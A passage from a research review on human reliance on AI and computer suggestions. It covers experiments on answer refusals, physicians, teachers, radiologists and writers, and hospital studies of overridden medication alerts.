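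In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6% and 3%. The other three experiments added stakes for some participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the fifth experiment, the AI's advice appeared without anyone asking for it.

| | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
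|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third experiment, no stakes | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third experiment, stakes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth experiment, no stakes | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth experiment, stakes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth experiment, no stakes | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth experiment, stakes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The fall in right answers is better evidence of replaced judgment than the fall in refusals, because someone who has no idea loses nothing by passing on the AI's guess when nothing is at stake. Across the three experiments, people without stakes were right on 27.5% of questions when they had no AI and on 9.2% when they had it, so they lost about two-thirds of the right answers they would otherwise have given. In the one experiment that measured confidence, average confidence was 76 out of 100 for people with the AI and no stakes, compared with 30 for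 people who had no AI.

In the fifth experiment, stakes partly reversed the loss, raising the share of right answers among people who saw the AI's advice from 7% to 14%. The advice was equally bad in both groups, so people must have known or worked out some answers that they did not use when nothing depended on them. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick similarly reported in 2000 that people made fewer errors of commission when they were held accountable for their accuracy.

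Even so, people in the fifth experiment lost an average of about 6.5 cents per question under the payment rule when they had the AI's advice, and less than 1 cent without it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of stakes on refusals, but found no clear sign of this in any of the three experiments.

### Physicians who saw the outcomes

In the film and puzzle experiments, people had to supply the evidence against a suggestion from their own memory or reasoning, but in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) they saw it on the screen. The researchers recruited physicians online and asked them to treat 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a drug still in development and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether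 to give the drug and then learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were worthless because both groups responded to the drug in the same way.

In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

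| | Highly sensitive | Less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| First experiment: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Second experiment: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Second experiment: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels when they gave the drug, and after 60 patients they still believed it worked better in the group with the favorable label.

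The participants did learn something, since their ratings for highly sensitive patients are close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered in both experiments. They may have noticed how many treated patients recovered but not subtracted those who would have recovered anyway. Psychologists call the resulting belief an illusion of causality, and it is common when treatment and recovery are both frequent, with or without an AI.

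The labels also affected what evidence the physicians collected. In the first experiment, the average physician withheld the drug from only about three of the 30 highly sensitive patients, leaving almost nobody to compare with the treated ones. By a rough calculation, chance alone would typically have produced a gap of nearly 30 points between the drug's apparent effects in the two groups. Physicians reported an average gap of 18.5 points, which no physician could have ruled out from their own patients, so those who started out believing the labels had some reason to keep believing them.

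The belief that the useless drug worked is harder to justify. In the second experiment, the average physician treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated. With groups of that size, the recovery rates of treated and untreated patients would usually have differed by no more than about 12 points, which is hard to reconcile with effectiveness ratings of 68 and 47.

Vinas and colleagues did not test a group without AI labels, so their results don't show how much of this was due to the AI. In an earlier study, they had found the same pattern among members of the public, using labels not attributed to an AI. Labels from a hospital committee might have had the same effect. The researchers had also expected physicians who thought the AI more reliable to follow its labels more closely, but they found no sign of that in the first experiment, the only one in which they asked about its reliability.

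### Wrong suggestions and missing ones

Every patient in those experiments came with a label that a physician could question, so the experiments did not test errors of omission, where there is no label to question. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) studied both wrong and missing labels in one task. Their 18 clinicians, all medical students or graduates, marked the medical terms in patients' notes and matched each to one of more than 400,000 standard labels. In the second half of the study, most of them worked with software that had already marked and labeled about three-quarters of the terms. The software is old now, but the study shows how people treat different parts of the same output.

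| Error in the software's output | Share that clinicians let through |
|---|---|
| Wrong label on a real term | 17% (median) |
| Mark on text that needed none | 33% (average) |
| No mark on a real term | 42% (median), compared with 26% among clinicians without suggestions |

The clinicians caught most of the wrong labels. Median acceptance was slightly higher, at 20%, in the group that also saw wrongly marked text. However, when the software suggested "persistence", a label that means mental perseverance, for a patient with a persistent cough, ten clinicians accepted it without opening the definition, which was one click away.

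Clinicians who received suggestions found a median of 58% of the terms that the software had left unmarked, compared with 74% for clinicians without suggestions. Only three people worked without suggestions, so that comparison is weak by itself. But Levy and colleagues also compared each group with its own earlier work. Clinicians who received suggestions found 12 percentage points fewer of these terms than in the first half, while those without suggestions found 4 points more.

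A missing suggestion is harder to correct than a wrong one because, as with a miss on a medical image, nothing marks the place to look. The reader has to search the rest of the note, and good suggestions leave fewer phrases to find there. Suppose a note has 500 phrases and 100 of them need a label. For someone starting from scratch, that is one in every five phrases. If the software has already marked 76 of the 100, only 24 of the remaining 424 phrases need a label, or about one in 18.

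Someone who weighs effort against reward might therefore search less on purpose. But these clinicians did not think they were searching less. In the exit survey, all of them said the suggestions had made it easier to find the remaining terms. One wrote that they had double-checked for unmarked parts, although the share of the remaining terms that this clinician found had fallen from 63% to 37%.

People notice that the right answer is missing more readily when they expect it to be. In the first half of the study, the software offered ten possible labels for each term that a clinician marked. One group used a version from which the researchers had removed some right labels. This group searched further 82% of the time when the software normally failed to list the right label, and 73% of the time when the researchers had removed it. Some chose a related label instead, such as "ultrasonography"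 for an echocardiogram.

### Opinion and style

Facts cannot refute a suggestion about what to think or how to phrase it. For opinions, researchers therefore cannot calculate the shares of wrong and right suggestions that people override, and have to study how suggestions change what people write. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1,291 sessions from an earlier experiment in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggested text whenever they paused, from an assistant biased for or against social media. The researchers also interviewed 19 people who had just done a similar task, replaying each person's session as they talked.

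The interviewees often overrode suggestions, usually on evidence that only they had. They rejected text that did not sound like them, did not match their experience or was more negative than they wanted to be. But many accepted anything they broadly agreed with, or that did not contradict what they planned to say, and several admired the polished prose. Two said they came to trust the assistant and began accepting sentences without reading them to the end.

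One writer had planned to focus on the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news and harassment. "Ultimately, no matter how negative the suggestions were, they weren't wrong," the writer said. The writer did judge whether the suggestions were true, but the assistant had taken over the earlier step of deciding what to write about.

The logged sessions show the same effect in many more people. Those who wrote with the critical assistant devoted more of their text to addiction, bullying and loneliness, while those with the favorable one wrote more about global connections. On average, about 31% of the text came from accepted suggestions, but the suggestions also seem to have influenced what people wrote themselves. People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had 1.65 times the odds of writing about it in their own words. This may be partly because the assistant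 based its suggestions on what people had already typed. The difference between the two assistants is better evidence, because the writers did not choose which one they got.

A suggestion could influence what people wrote about even when they rejected it. Two interviewees who disagreed with the assistant said it made them want to argue back, so they wrote about the subject it had raised. A count of overrides would include their rejections but miss this influence.

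Wording seems easier to override than content. The interviewees shortened sentences and swapped in words they used more often, but they usually kept the underlying idea. They could tell at once that a sentence did not sound like them, but they had no similar way to tell which topics they would have thought of on their own, just as nothing in the medical notes pointed to the unmarked terms.

### When accepting without checking is reasonable

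Under the checking rule in the previous section, accepting suggestions unchecked can be sensible if they are usually right. Shaw and Nave agree that cognitive surrender is not inherently irrational. Vinas and colleagues concede that their physicians, who knew nothing about the disease, may have been right to defer to a system they assumed someone had validated.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their experiments rule out this defense because the AI's advice was almost always wrong. But participants could not have known that the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong. The researchers also tried the questions on three stronger models, which were often right on all but the hardest, so a participant used to such models had reason to expect good advice. As the researchers acknowledge, it remains untested whether refusals fall as far when the AI is usually right.

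The defense also applies to much of the other evidence. The people solving puzzles did not know at first that the chatbot would be wrong about half the time. About 85% of the suggested labels in the medical notes were right, and the clinicians still caught most of the wrong ones.

People can also hold on to a judgment they have already formed. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from AI systems, and when a team was right at first, the AI misled it only 1.7% of the time. That figure is low, though it seems to include questions the AI got right and so understates overreliance. The rate rose above 10% when the AI systems agreed on a wrong answer. Agreement is normally a sign that an answer is right, so people who weigh evidence would also be misled more often when the systems agree on a wrong one.

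If people accept suggestions because the suggestions are usually right, they should accept fewer from an AI that they know is less accurate. The image-recognition experiment by Suresh and colleagues found no such adjustment among people who had learned the model's accuracy. Shaw and Nave's third experiment gave more mixed results. Payment and feedback made people much more selective, but they still accepted 58% of the chatbot's wrong answers. People in the same condition missed only 36% of the puzzles when they had no chatbot. They had seen at most six of the chatbot's answers, which may have been too few to change a good opinion of chatbots formed elsewhere.

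The unmarked medical terms are a harder case. A habit of searching less may save time on average, even if nobody chose it. But clinicians who do not realize they are searching less have no reason to search harder when a note is more important.

The defense that suggestions are "usually right" does not apply to opinions, where the phrase has no clear meaning. The writer who accepted the critical suggestions because they weren't wrong made no mistake that a check would have caught, but wrote a different essay from the one they had planned.

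## The view that people judge by what they believe AI is good at

On this view, people question an AI's suggestions most on tasks they expect it to do badly. Someone who thinks AI is good at sums and bad at jokes will accept a wrong total but challenge a wrong reading of a joke. If the AI gets sums wrong as often as it misreads jokes, that person will miss most of its errors in sums.

In the override rule, a belief about what AI is good at is part of *p*, the chance that a suggestion of a given category is right. People have to guess *p* if nobody tells them. Once they know the AI's accuracy on the task, their guess should no longer matter, and they should give its suggestions the same weight as those from any equally accurate source. If they still treat AI suggestions differently, the override rule is incomplete.

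The strongest evidence for this view comes from experiments that show people the same case and the same suggestion under different labels. A difference in how people respond therefore cannot come from errors being easier to spot under one label, or from a tendency to follow whatever is on the screen.

### Objective and subjective tasks

Psychologists long assumed that people distrust algorithms. In 1954, Paul Meehl wrote that simple formulas predicted better than human experts, and that the experts were skeptical of this. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed what researchers call algorithm aversion, in which people became less likely to choose an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even over a less accurate human forecaster.

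*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found the opposite among people who had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Participants gave an estimate, saw advice and could then revise their estimate. The advice was always an average of other people's estimates, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an algorithm. The table gives the weight of advice, where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it.

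| Task | Advice "from other people" | Advice "from an algorithm" |
|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Predict a song's place in the charts | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predict how much one stranger would like another | 0.26 | 0.38 |

Specialists did not expect this result. Logg and colleagues described the third task to 119 researchers, whom they recruited mainly through a society for the study of judgment. On average, the researchers predicted that people would give the human advice 0.14 more weight, but people gave it about 0.11 less.

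The advice in the first task was 163 pounds and the person weighed 164, so participants would have been more accurate if they had given it more weight under either label. None of these results showed overreliance. The preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals who made forecasts for a living gave the algorithm less weight than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result.

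Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, argue that how people react to algorithms depends on the task. They find that people trust algorithms less with subjective tasks, which depend on opinion or intuition, than with objective ones, which involve measurable facts. In *Let the Machine Decide*, a shorter account, they attribute this to a belief that machines share human logic but lack emotion and intuition, and add that this belief is becoming less accurate.

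One of their tests used four Facebook advertisements for dating or financial advice from a human or an algorithm. *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020), a summary from Boston University, reports that people clicked on the dating advertisement more often when the advice came from a human, while the source made no difference for financial advice. In another test, more people clicked on algorithmic dating advice when the advertisement said that quantifiable data was the best way to choose whom to date. So whether people see a task as objective depends partly on how it is described.

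The two sets of results seem to conflict on romance, where Logg and colleagues found a preference for the algorithm. But their participants were predicting someone else's ratings, which is close to a factual question, while the advertisements offered advice about the reader's own love life. Clicks also measure whose advice people want rather than what they do with advice they already have. People who would never ask an AI about dating have no suggestion to override, so they don't affect the override rate.

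### Who people think is better at the task

If people judge advice by what they believe AI is good at, those who expect the AI to do better than a human should use its advice more. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022) tested this by asking participants which of the two they thought was better. Participants answered 32 questions on one of four tasks by marking a sliding scale between two options, and could move the marker after seeing advice. The researchers told everyone that the source was 80% accurate and changed only whether they called it an AI or a human.

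| Task | Source participants thought better | Moved after "human" advice | Moved after "AI" advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the period of a painting | AI | 46.0% | 52.3% |
| Name the city in a photograph | AI | 48.2% | 54.5% |
| Guess income from census details | AI | 41.8% | 47.5% |
| Spot sarcasm in an online post | Human | 39.8% | 34.0% |

The label's effect reversed on the one task where people thought humans were better. Among participants who changed their answers, the label made no clear difference to how much they changed them. Vodrahalli and colleagues conclude that people first decide whether to use advice and then how much to use, and that belief about the source affects only the first decision.

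The effect is modest. The gaps in the table are about 6 percentage points, and moving the marker includes becoming more confident in the same answer. Participants whose belief in their source was one standard deviation stronger had about 1.3 times the odds of moving the marker. Confidence in their own first answer mattered more, with one standard deviation more confidence lowering the odds by about 44%. The researchers asked about beliefs after the task, so people may have been justifying what they had just done, although a check on a small group found no systematic change in beliefs from before to after.

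In a study of 37 dermatologists deciding whether to biopsy a skin lesion, participants changed their decisions after 29.7% of suggestions labeled as AI and 29.8% of those labeled as human. The group is too small to rule out a gap like the ones in the table.

Most of this evidence is older than today's chatbots, which write easily about feelings and opinions. If people still thought machines were bad at this, labeling a persuasive message as AI-generated should make it less convincing. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested this with 1,601 people and found no drop in persuasiveness. *In Praise of Computation* (2025) reports that people choosing between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings split about evenly. Many moved toward the algorithm after learning something about it, and many others did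 not. An average can therefore hide two groups that behave differently, as it did among the Danish physicians described below.

### Marks that are too harsh or too lenient

People may also believe that an AI tends to err in a particular direction. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested how 1,339 teachers in Greece responded to a wrong mark. Each teacher saw one student's exercise in their own subject, a list showing which of its five answers were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. Some exercises had four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the proposed one was harsh. Others had only one, so the fair mark was 2 and the proposed one was lenient. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI.

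Teachers then gave their own mark. The researchers measured how far it was from the fair mark, in either direction, and called this distance the grading fairness gap. A teacher who kept the 5 had a gap of 3, and one who corrected it fully had a gap of 0.

| Average gap | Mark from a colleague | Mark from an AI | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh mark (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
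| Lenient mark (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

For harsh marks, the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap under the human label, after adjusting for differences between the teachers, such as age, subject and county. The unadjusted difference is 0.20 points, or about 14%. An average gap cannot show whether more teachers left the mark alone or whether they corrected it by smaller amounts.

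For lenient marks, the researchers found no clear effect of the label, but the interval is wide enough that the true effect could be as large as the one for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues also report that when they analyzed all the teachers together, the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks. The separate estimates give weaker support for this difference. If they are treated as independent, a difference that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

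Teachers corrected less of the error when the mark was lenient, whether it was labelled as coming from the AI or from a colleague. After their corrections, even a harsh mark from the AI was closer to the fair mark than a lenient one from a colleague. Many teachers may think it worse to mark a student too low than too high, which would be a difference in *R* and *W* unrelated to AI.

The label's effect on harsh marks is harder to explain that way. The list showed which answers were right, so a teacher could work out the fair mark in seconds. With evidence that strong, neither the source of the suggested mark nor the effort of checking it should have mattered.

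Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence in an AI. Teachers rated the grader's ability, fairness and other qualities after the marking, and the researchers attribute about 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks to perceived ability. But the ratings do not fit this explanation well, because teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's for both harsh and lenient marks. Megalokonomou also said in an interview for Dolan's *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (2026) that teachers thought the AI less competent but still deferred to it more.

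The part of the label's effect that runs through perceived ability is the label's effect on that rating multiplied by the rating's association with the outcome. If the AI label lowered perceived ability and the product is still positive, teachers who rated the grader as less able must have left larger errors in place, which is the opposite of deferring to a competent machine. Elsewhere, the paper states that the AI label went with higher perceived ability, which contradicts its own comparison of the ratings. The label's effect on harsh marks is therefore much better established than the reason for it.

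The label's effect also differed by subject taught, but not in the way Castelo and colleagues would have predicted. The label widened the gap for harsh marks by 0.53 points among humanities teachers and had no clear effect among science and mathematics teachers. One teacher wrote that AI is "fair and accurate in science subjects" but not good at grading the humanities. If humanities teachers in general think so, they should have been the most suspicious of the AI's marks. However, the comparison between subjects is rough, and a list of right and wrong answers makes a humanities exercise about as objective as a science one.

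Every proposed mark in the experiment was wrong, so it cannot show whether the label changed how well teachers told correct marks from wrong ones. Teachers who deferred more to harsh AI marks might also have left more correct marks alone if there had been any. In a registered plan for a later experiment, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (2025), the same researchers propose to measure whether teachers can tell good AI advice from bad.

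### Missed lesions and false alarms

Radiologists also seem to treat an AI's errors differently depending on whether its scores are too high or too low. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, asked 92 radiologists to score both breasts in 15 mammograms on a standard scale from 1 to 5, where higher scores are more suspicious. The researchers wrote the suggested scores themselves but told the radiologists that a real AI had produced them. Of the 30 suggestions, 22 were right, four were too high and four were too low.

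Radiologists' scores were too low 73% of the time when the AI's suggestion was too low, and too high 58% of the time when the suggestion was too high. This difference may mean that radiologists believe an AI more readily when it gives the all-clear.

The figures do not support that conclusion, because they include errors that radiologists would have made anyway. Suppose that without a suggestion, 65% of radiologists would have scored the first four breasts too low and 20% would have scored the other four too high. The AI would then have added 8 percentage points of error for the first four and 38 for the other four, so the false alarms would have had much more influence. The study had no randomly assigned group without AI, so the real error rates without a suggestion are unknown. Radiologists chose not to open the suggestion in 16% of cases, but those cases may not be a fair substitute for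 such a group, because radiologists may have skipped the suggestion mainly when they found a mammogram easy.

The two kinds of error also came from different images, since an AI can miss an abnormality only in a breast that has one, and there were only four images of each kind. Radiologists largely ignored one of the four suggestions that were too high. If only 10% of them made the same error as the AI on that image, the average for the other three would be 74%, almost the same as for the suggestions that were too low.

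A second part of the study tried to change radiologists' beliefs directly. Before starting, one group watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, a second watched one about its weaknesses, a third watched one about both, and a fourth watched nothing. The groups made about the same number of errors. This is weak evidence against the view, because a typical group had only about 13 radiologists and one video may not have changed what they believed.

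### The same result from an AI and from a dipstick

Danish physicians gave an AI less weight than a familiar test. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, gave 372 primary care physicians six descriptions of patients who might have a urinary tract infection. For each patient, the physician estimated the chance of infection and decided whether to prescribe antibiotics, then saw a positive or negative result and answered again. The researchers told some physicians that the result came from a dipstick, a cheap urine test they used all the time, and told the rest that it came from an AI tool that drew on the patient's records and the current dipstick result.

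The researchers gave both groups the same accuracy figures. The test was positive for 80% of infected patients and 40% of uninfected ones, so a positive result doubles the odds of infection. A negative result is more informative. It occurs in 20% of infected patients and 60% of uninfected ones, so it cuts the odds by two-thirds.

Physicians changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result, and by 7.6 points (41%) less after the same result from the AI. The table uses the study's estimates to show where a physician who started at 50% would typically end up.

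| Result | Bayes' rule | Dipstick | AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 67% | 68% | 65% |
| Negative | 25% | 23% | 35% |

Physicians responded differently to the AI and the dipstick mostly when the result was negative, and this difference carried over to treatment. Physicians who had planned to prescribe antibiotics were 15 percentage points less likely to drop the plan after a negative result from the AI than after one from the dipstick. After a positive result, the source made no clear difference to whether they started a prescription. Fear of missing an infection would not explain this by itself, since physicians in both groups had the same reason to fear it.

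The average again combines two groups. About 34% of physicians with the AI tool hardly changed their estimates in most cases, compared with 7% of those with the dipstick. The others responded to a positive AI result as strongly as to a positive dipstick, but still underreacted to a negative one. Physicians who ignored the AI tended to write that they did not trust it or could not see how it worked, while those who used it mentioned its accuracy or the extra data it drew on. Neither age nor familiarity with generative AI predicted who would use the tool.

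This is the best evidence that beliefs about AI matter even when people know its accuracy, but there are two objections. One is that the tool was new to physicians as well as being an AI. Huang and colleagues think physicians handled the dipstick well because their training includes the rule that a negative result is good for ruling out infection. Physicians had no such rule for the AI. They might have handled an unfamiliar laboratory test with the same accuracy just as badly, but the experiment did not include one.

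The other objection is that two equally accurate results are not always equally informative. The AI tool combined the dipstick result with the patient's history, and the physicians had already used some of that history in their first estimates. Part of the AI's result therefore repeated what they knew, whereas a dipstick result alone was entirely new. This overlap would be a reasonable basis for discounting the AI, but it does not seem to be why the physicians did so. In a later part of the experiment, they saw results from both sources, and some learned that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account. Those who learned this should have moved their estimates about 7 points less than physicians who believed the two results were independent, but they moved them by practically the same amount. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues,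 2026) reports the same two mistakes among radiologists, who gave AI predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew.

The physicians deferred less to the AI than to the dipstick, while the teachers deferred more to the AI's harsh marks than to a colleague's. We can't test the view by inferring from these results that people believe AI is a strict marker and a poor diagnostician, because beliefs inferred this way would fit any result. The teachers' ratings are the only direct measure of belief in their experiment, and they are the opposite of what the view predicts.

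### Beliefs after people learn the AI's accuracy

Telling people that a tool is 80% accurate may not convince them. One Danish physician wrote, "I don't trust its validity", and someone who doubts the figure can reasonably keep using a lower *p*. Seeing the AI's answers checked one by one should make it harder to keep a mistaken belief about its accuracy.

In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment, described earlier, doctors learned after each of 30 cases whether the AI had been right, which it was about 71% of the time. They were still about three times as likely to accept a wrong diagnosis from the AI when their trust in it was high as when it was lower. Laypeople answering science questions showed a similar pattern.

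This does not establish that trust caused the difference. Nobody assigned the doctors a level of trust, and the figures pool cases from only 20 doctors, so the high-trust cases may come largely from a few trusting people. Doctors who know less also have more to gain from the AI, so they might trust it more, and their lack of knowledge might also make them worse at spotting its mistakes.

Reasonable people can also keep some of their initial beliefs about an AI after seeing 30 cases. Suppose two people expect an AI to be right 60% and 80% of the time, and each holds that expectation as firmly as if they had already seen 20 of its answers. They then see 30 more, of which 24 are right. The first person should now expect 72% and the second 80%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 8. If only three of the 30 answers belong to the category they disagree about, and the AI does equally well there,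 the gap in that category shrinks only to about 17 points. People who rarely see a category will therefore keep their initial beliefs about it for a long time.

In the painting task, Vodrahalli and colleagues told different groups that the advice was 65%, 80% or 95% accurate, although every group received the same advice. In the 80% group, participants who thought their source was better were more likely to use its advice. This belief made no difference in the 65% group, and in the 95% group the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. If stated accuracy replaced belief, belief should have had no effect in any group, and if belief worked independently of stated accuracy, its effect should have been similar in all three.

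The original work on algorithm aversion suggests that seeing an AI's record can even widen the difference in how people treat AI and human sources. Logg and colleagues recount that participants who had seen no results chose the algorithm more often than themselves or another person. After seeing it make mistakes, participants turned against it, though they forgave similar mistakes in a human.

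## Do clinicians override the wrong suggestions?

Hospitals have logged clinicians' responses to computer suggestions for more than twenty years, mostly in prescribing. The logs show how often clinicians override each kind of suggestion, but someone has to review the patients' charts and judge each case to find out whether they override the wrong ones.

### Eight kinds of medication alert

When a doctor orders a drug electronically, software compares the order with the patient's record and may display an alert, for example that the patient is allergic to the drug or that the dose is too high for someone with weak kidneys. Most of this software applies rules written by experts rather than learning from data. The alert appears after the doctor has chosen a drug, so the order is like the first answer in a two-step experiment. Overriding the alert means keeping the order, which is the right decision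 if the alert is a false alarm and underreliance if it is justified.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which prescribers overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Of these, an outpatient study by Nanji and colleagues is the most useful for comparing categories, because it covers eight types of alert in one setting. Its reviewers also judged whether overrides of each type were appropriate. The last column of the table below combines the override and appropriateness rates.

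| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred drug available | 85.0% | 57% | 37 |
| Unsuitable for patient's age | 79.0% | 39% | 48 |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 69 |
| Allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6 |
| Interaction between two drug classes | 69.7% | 69% | 22 |
| Interaction between two drugs | 60.2% | 12% | 53 |
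| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 5 |
| Interaction between a drug and a class | 24.4% | 88% | 3 |

Prescribers overrode allergy and kidney alerts almost equally often, but they were usually right to override the allergy alerts and usually wrong to override the kidney alerts, a difference that override rates alone don't show.

### What justifies an override

The evidence that justifies an override depends on the type of alert. For an allergy alert, a record that the patient has since taken the drug without a reaction is strong evidence of a false alarm. Clinicians may have good reason to override a duplicate-drug alert if the patient needs two strengths of the same drug or is switching from one drug to another.

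Past tolerance is much weaker evidence against a kidney alert, because the patient's kidneys may have declined since the drug was last safe. Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, reviewed 289 overrides of kidney alerts. They judged 29% appropriate, after looking for signs that kidney function had dipped only temporarily or was close to the cut-off, or that the prescriber had already tried a substitute or started with the lowest dose. Prescribers' usual reason was that the patient had tolerated the drug before, but only 32% of the overrides with that reason were appropriate. Overrides were appropriate in 36% of renewed prescriptions and 5% of new ones.

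Prescribers often accept a warning that two drugs interact but keep both and promise to monitor the patient. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, checked whether prescribers kept this promise by looking for the relevant test within a set time, such as three days for methotrexate and 12 weeks for lithium. Of 121 otherwise acceptable overrides with such a promise, only 43 (36%) were followed by the test.

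Reviewers also disagree about what counts as appropriate. Cho's and Slight's teams studied the same clinics and years as Nanji and colleagues, and their override rates match the table almost exactly. But Slight and colleagues judged 68% of interaction overrides appropriate, compared with 12% in the table. They had first screened the overrides by how dangerous the drug combination was. If clinicians must also have taken the promised action or given a reason that the chart supports, the figure falls to 43%. *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides* (Edrees, Amato and Wong, 2020) reports 45% at another site, and one intensive care study in the review reports zero.

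The 12% figure for interactions is therefore doubtful. The difference between allergy and kidney alerts is more reliable, because even the 29% that Cho and colleagues found is far below 92%.

### What happened to the accepted alerts

Nanji and colleagues' reviewers judged only overrides, so nobody checked how many of the accepted alerts were false alarms. The study therefore didn't directly measure overreliance on alerts, which means changing an order because of a false alarm. Its figures do limit how much overreliance there could have been, if an appropriate override is taken as a sign of a false alarm.

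Out of 100 kidney alerts, prescribers overrode about 9 false alarms and 69 justified warnings, and they accepted the other 22. Overreliance, the share of false alarms they accepted, could be anywhere from zero, if none of those 22 were false alarms, to 70%, if all of them were. Underreliance, the share of justified warnings they overrode, could be anywhere from 76% to 100%. For allergy alerts, the same arithmetic puts overreliance between zero and 24%, and underreliance between 22% and 100%.

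Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, avoided this problem by judging accepted alerts too. They reviewed 382 alerts from an emergency department in Seoul, covering 20 kinds of medication alert chosen because doctors often overrode them. Of the alerts logged as overridden, 7% were clinically relevant, compared with 7.7% of those logged as accepted, so doctors seemed unable to tell relevant alerts from irrelevant ones.

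But the charts showed that many doctors had cancelled an order after an alert and then reissued it within 48 hours. The researchers counted these cases as overrides. Subtracting them leaves 27 of the 182 logged acceptances. On the corrected count, doctors overrode 340 of the 354 irrelevant alerts (96%) and 15 of the 28 relevant ones (54%), a gap of 42 percentage points. They wrongly accepted at most 14 irrelevant alerts, so overreliance was no higher than 4%.

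That gap is probably too large, because the reviewers judged relevance partly by whether an alert had helped the doctor, which made alerts that doctors followed more likely to count as relevant. The reviewers also agreed with one another only moderately. Still, a log that records a cancelled order as an acceptance can hide most of the difference in how doctors respond to relevant and irrelevant alerts.

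In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (Bauer, Busse and colleagues, 2025), pharmacists judged 647 alerts from a German hospital without regard to how anyone had responded to them. They found that 83% were correct in content, but only 16% mattered for the patient. For example, a warning that two blood-pressure drugs can together raise potassium to a dangerous level is correct, but it is of little use if the patient's potassium is normal. Duplicate and kidney alerts mattered most often, while allergy alerts never did. This fits the outpatient results, in which most allergy overrides were appropriate and most kidney overrides were not.

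The AI scores in the mammography experiment could be too high or too low, but an alert can be wrong only by being a false alarm. When the software misses a problem, there is no alert to override. In Bauer and colleagues' study, pharmacists made 244 interventions in patients' treatment, and 158 of them (65%) did not come from an alert.

### Alert fatigue

People who see many irrelevant alerts may start dismissing them without reading them, a habit clinicians call alert fatigue. If 7% of alerts are relevant and each alert takes half a minute to consider, a doctor spends about seven minutes considering alerts for each relevant one. Under the checking rule, ignoring alerts may be sensible unless the possible harm is serious.

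Prescribers at one American hospital seem to override drug allergy alerts at almost the same rate whether or not the potential harm is serious. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) analyzed all 101,492 allergy alerts that the hospital's prescribers received in 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. The rate was 98.5% when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening and 98.9% when it was not. It was 98.9% for patients who had received the drug before and 98.8% for those who had not.

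Many of these overrides may still have been right. Only 10% of the alerts were for the exact drug recorded as causing the allergy, and the rest were for related drugs. In 52% of alerts, the patient had received the ordered drug after the allergy was recorded. But prescribers were just as likely to override when the patient had not, so they do not seem to have relied on this history. Physicians told the researchers informally that they often know when a false alarm is coming and pick a meaningless reason from the menu, so the stated reasons are poor evidence of why they override.

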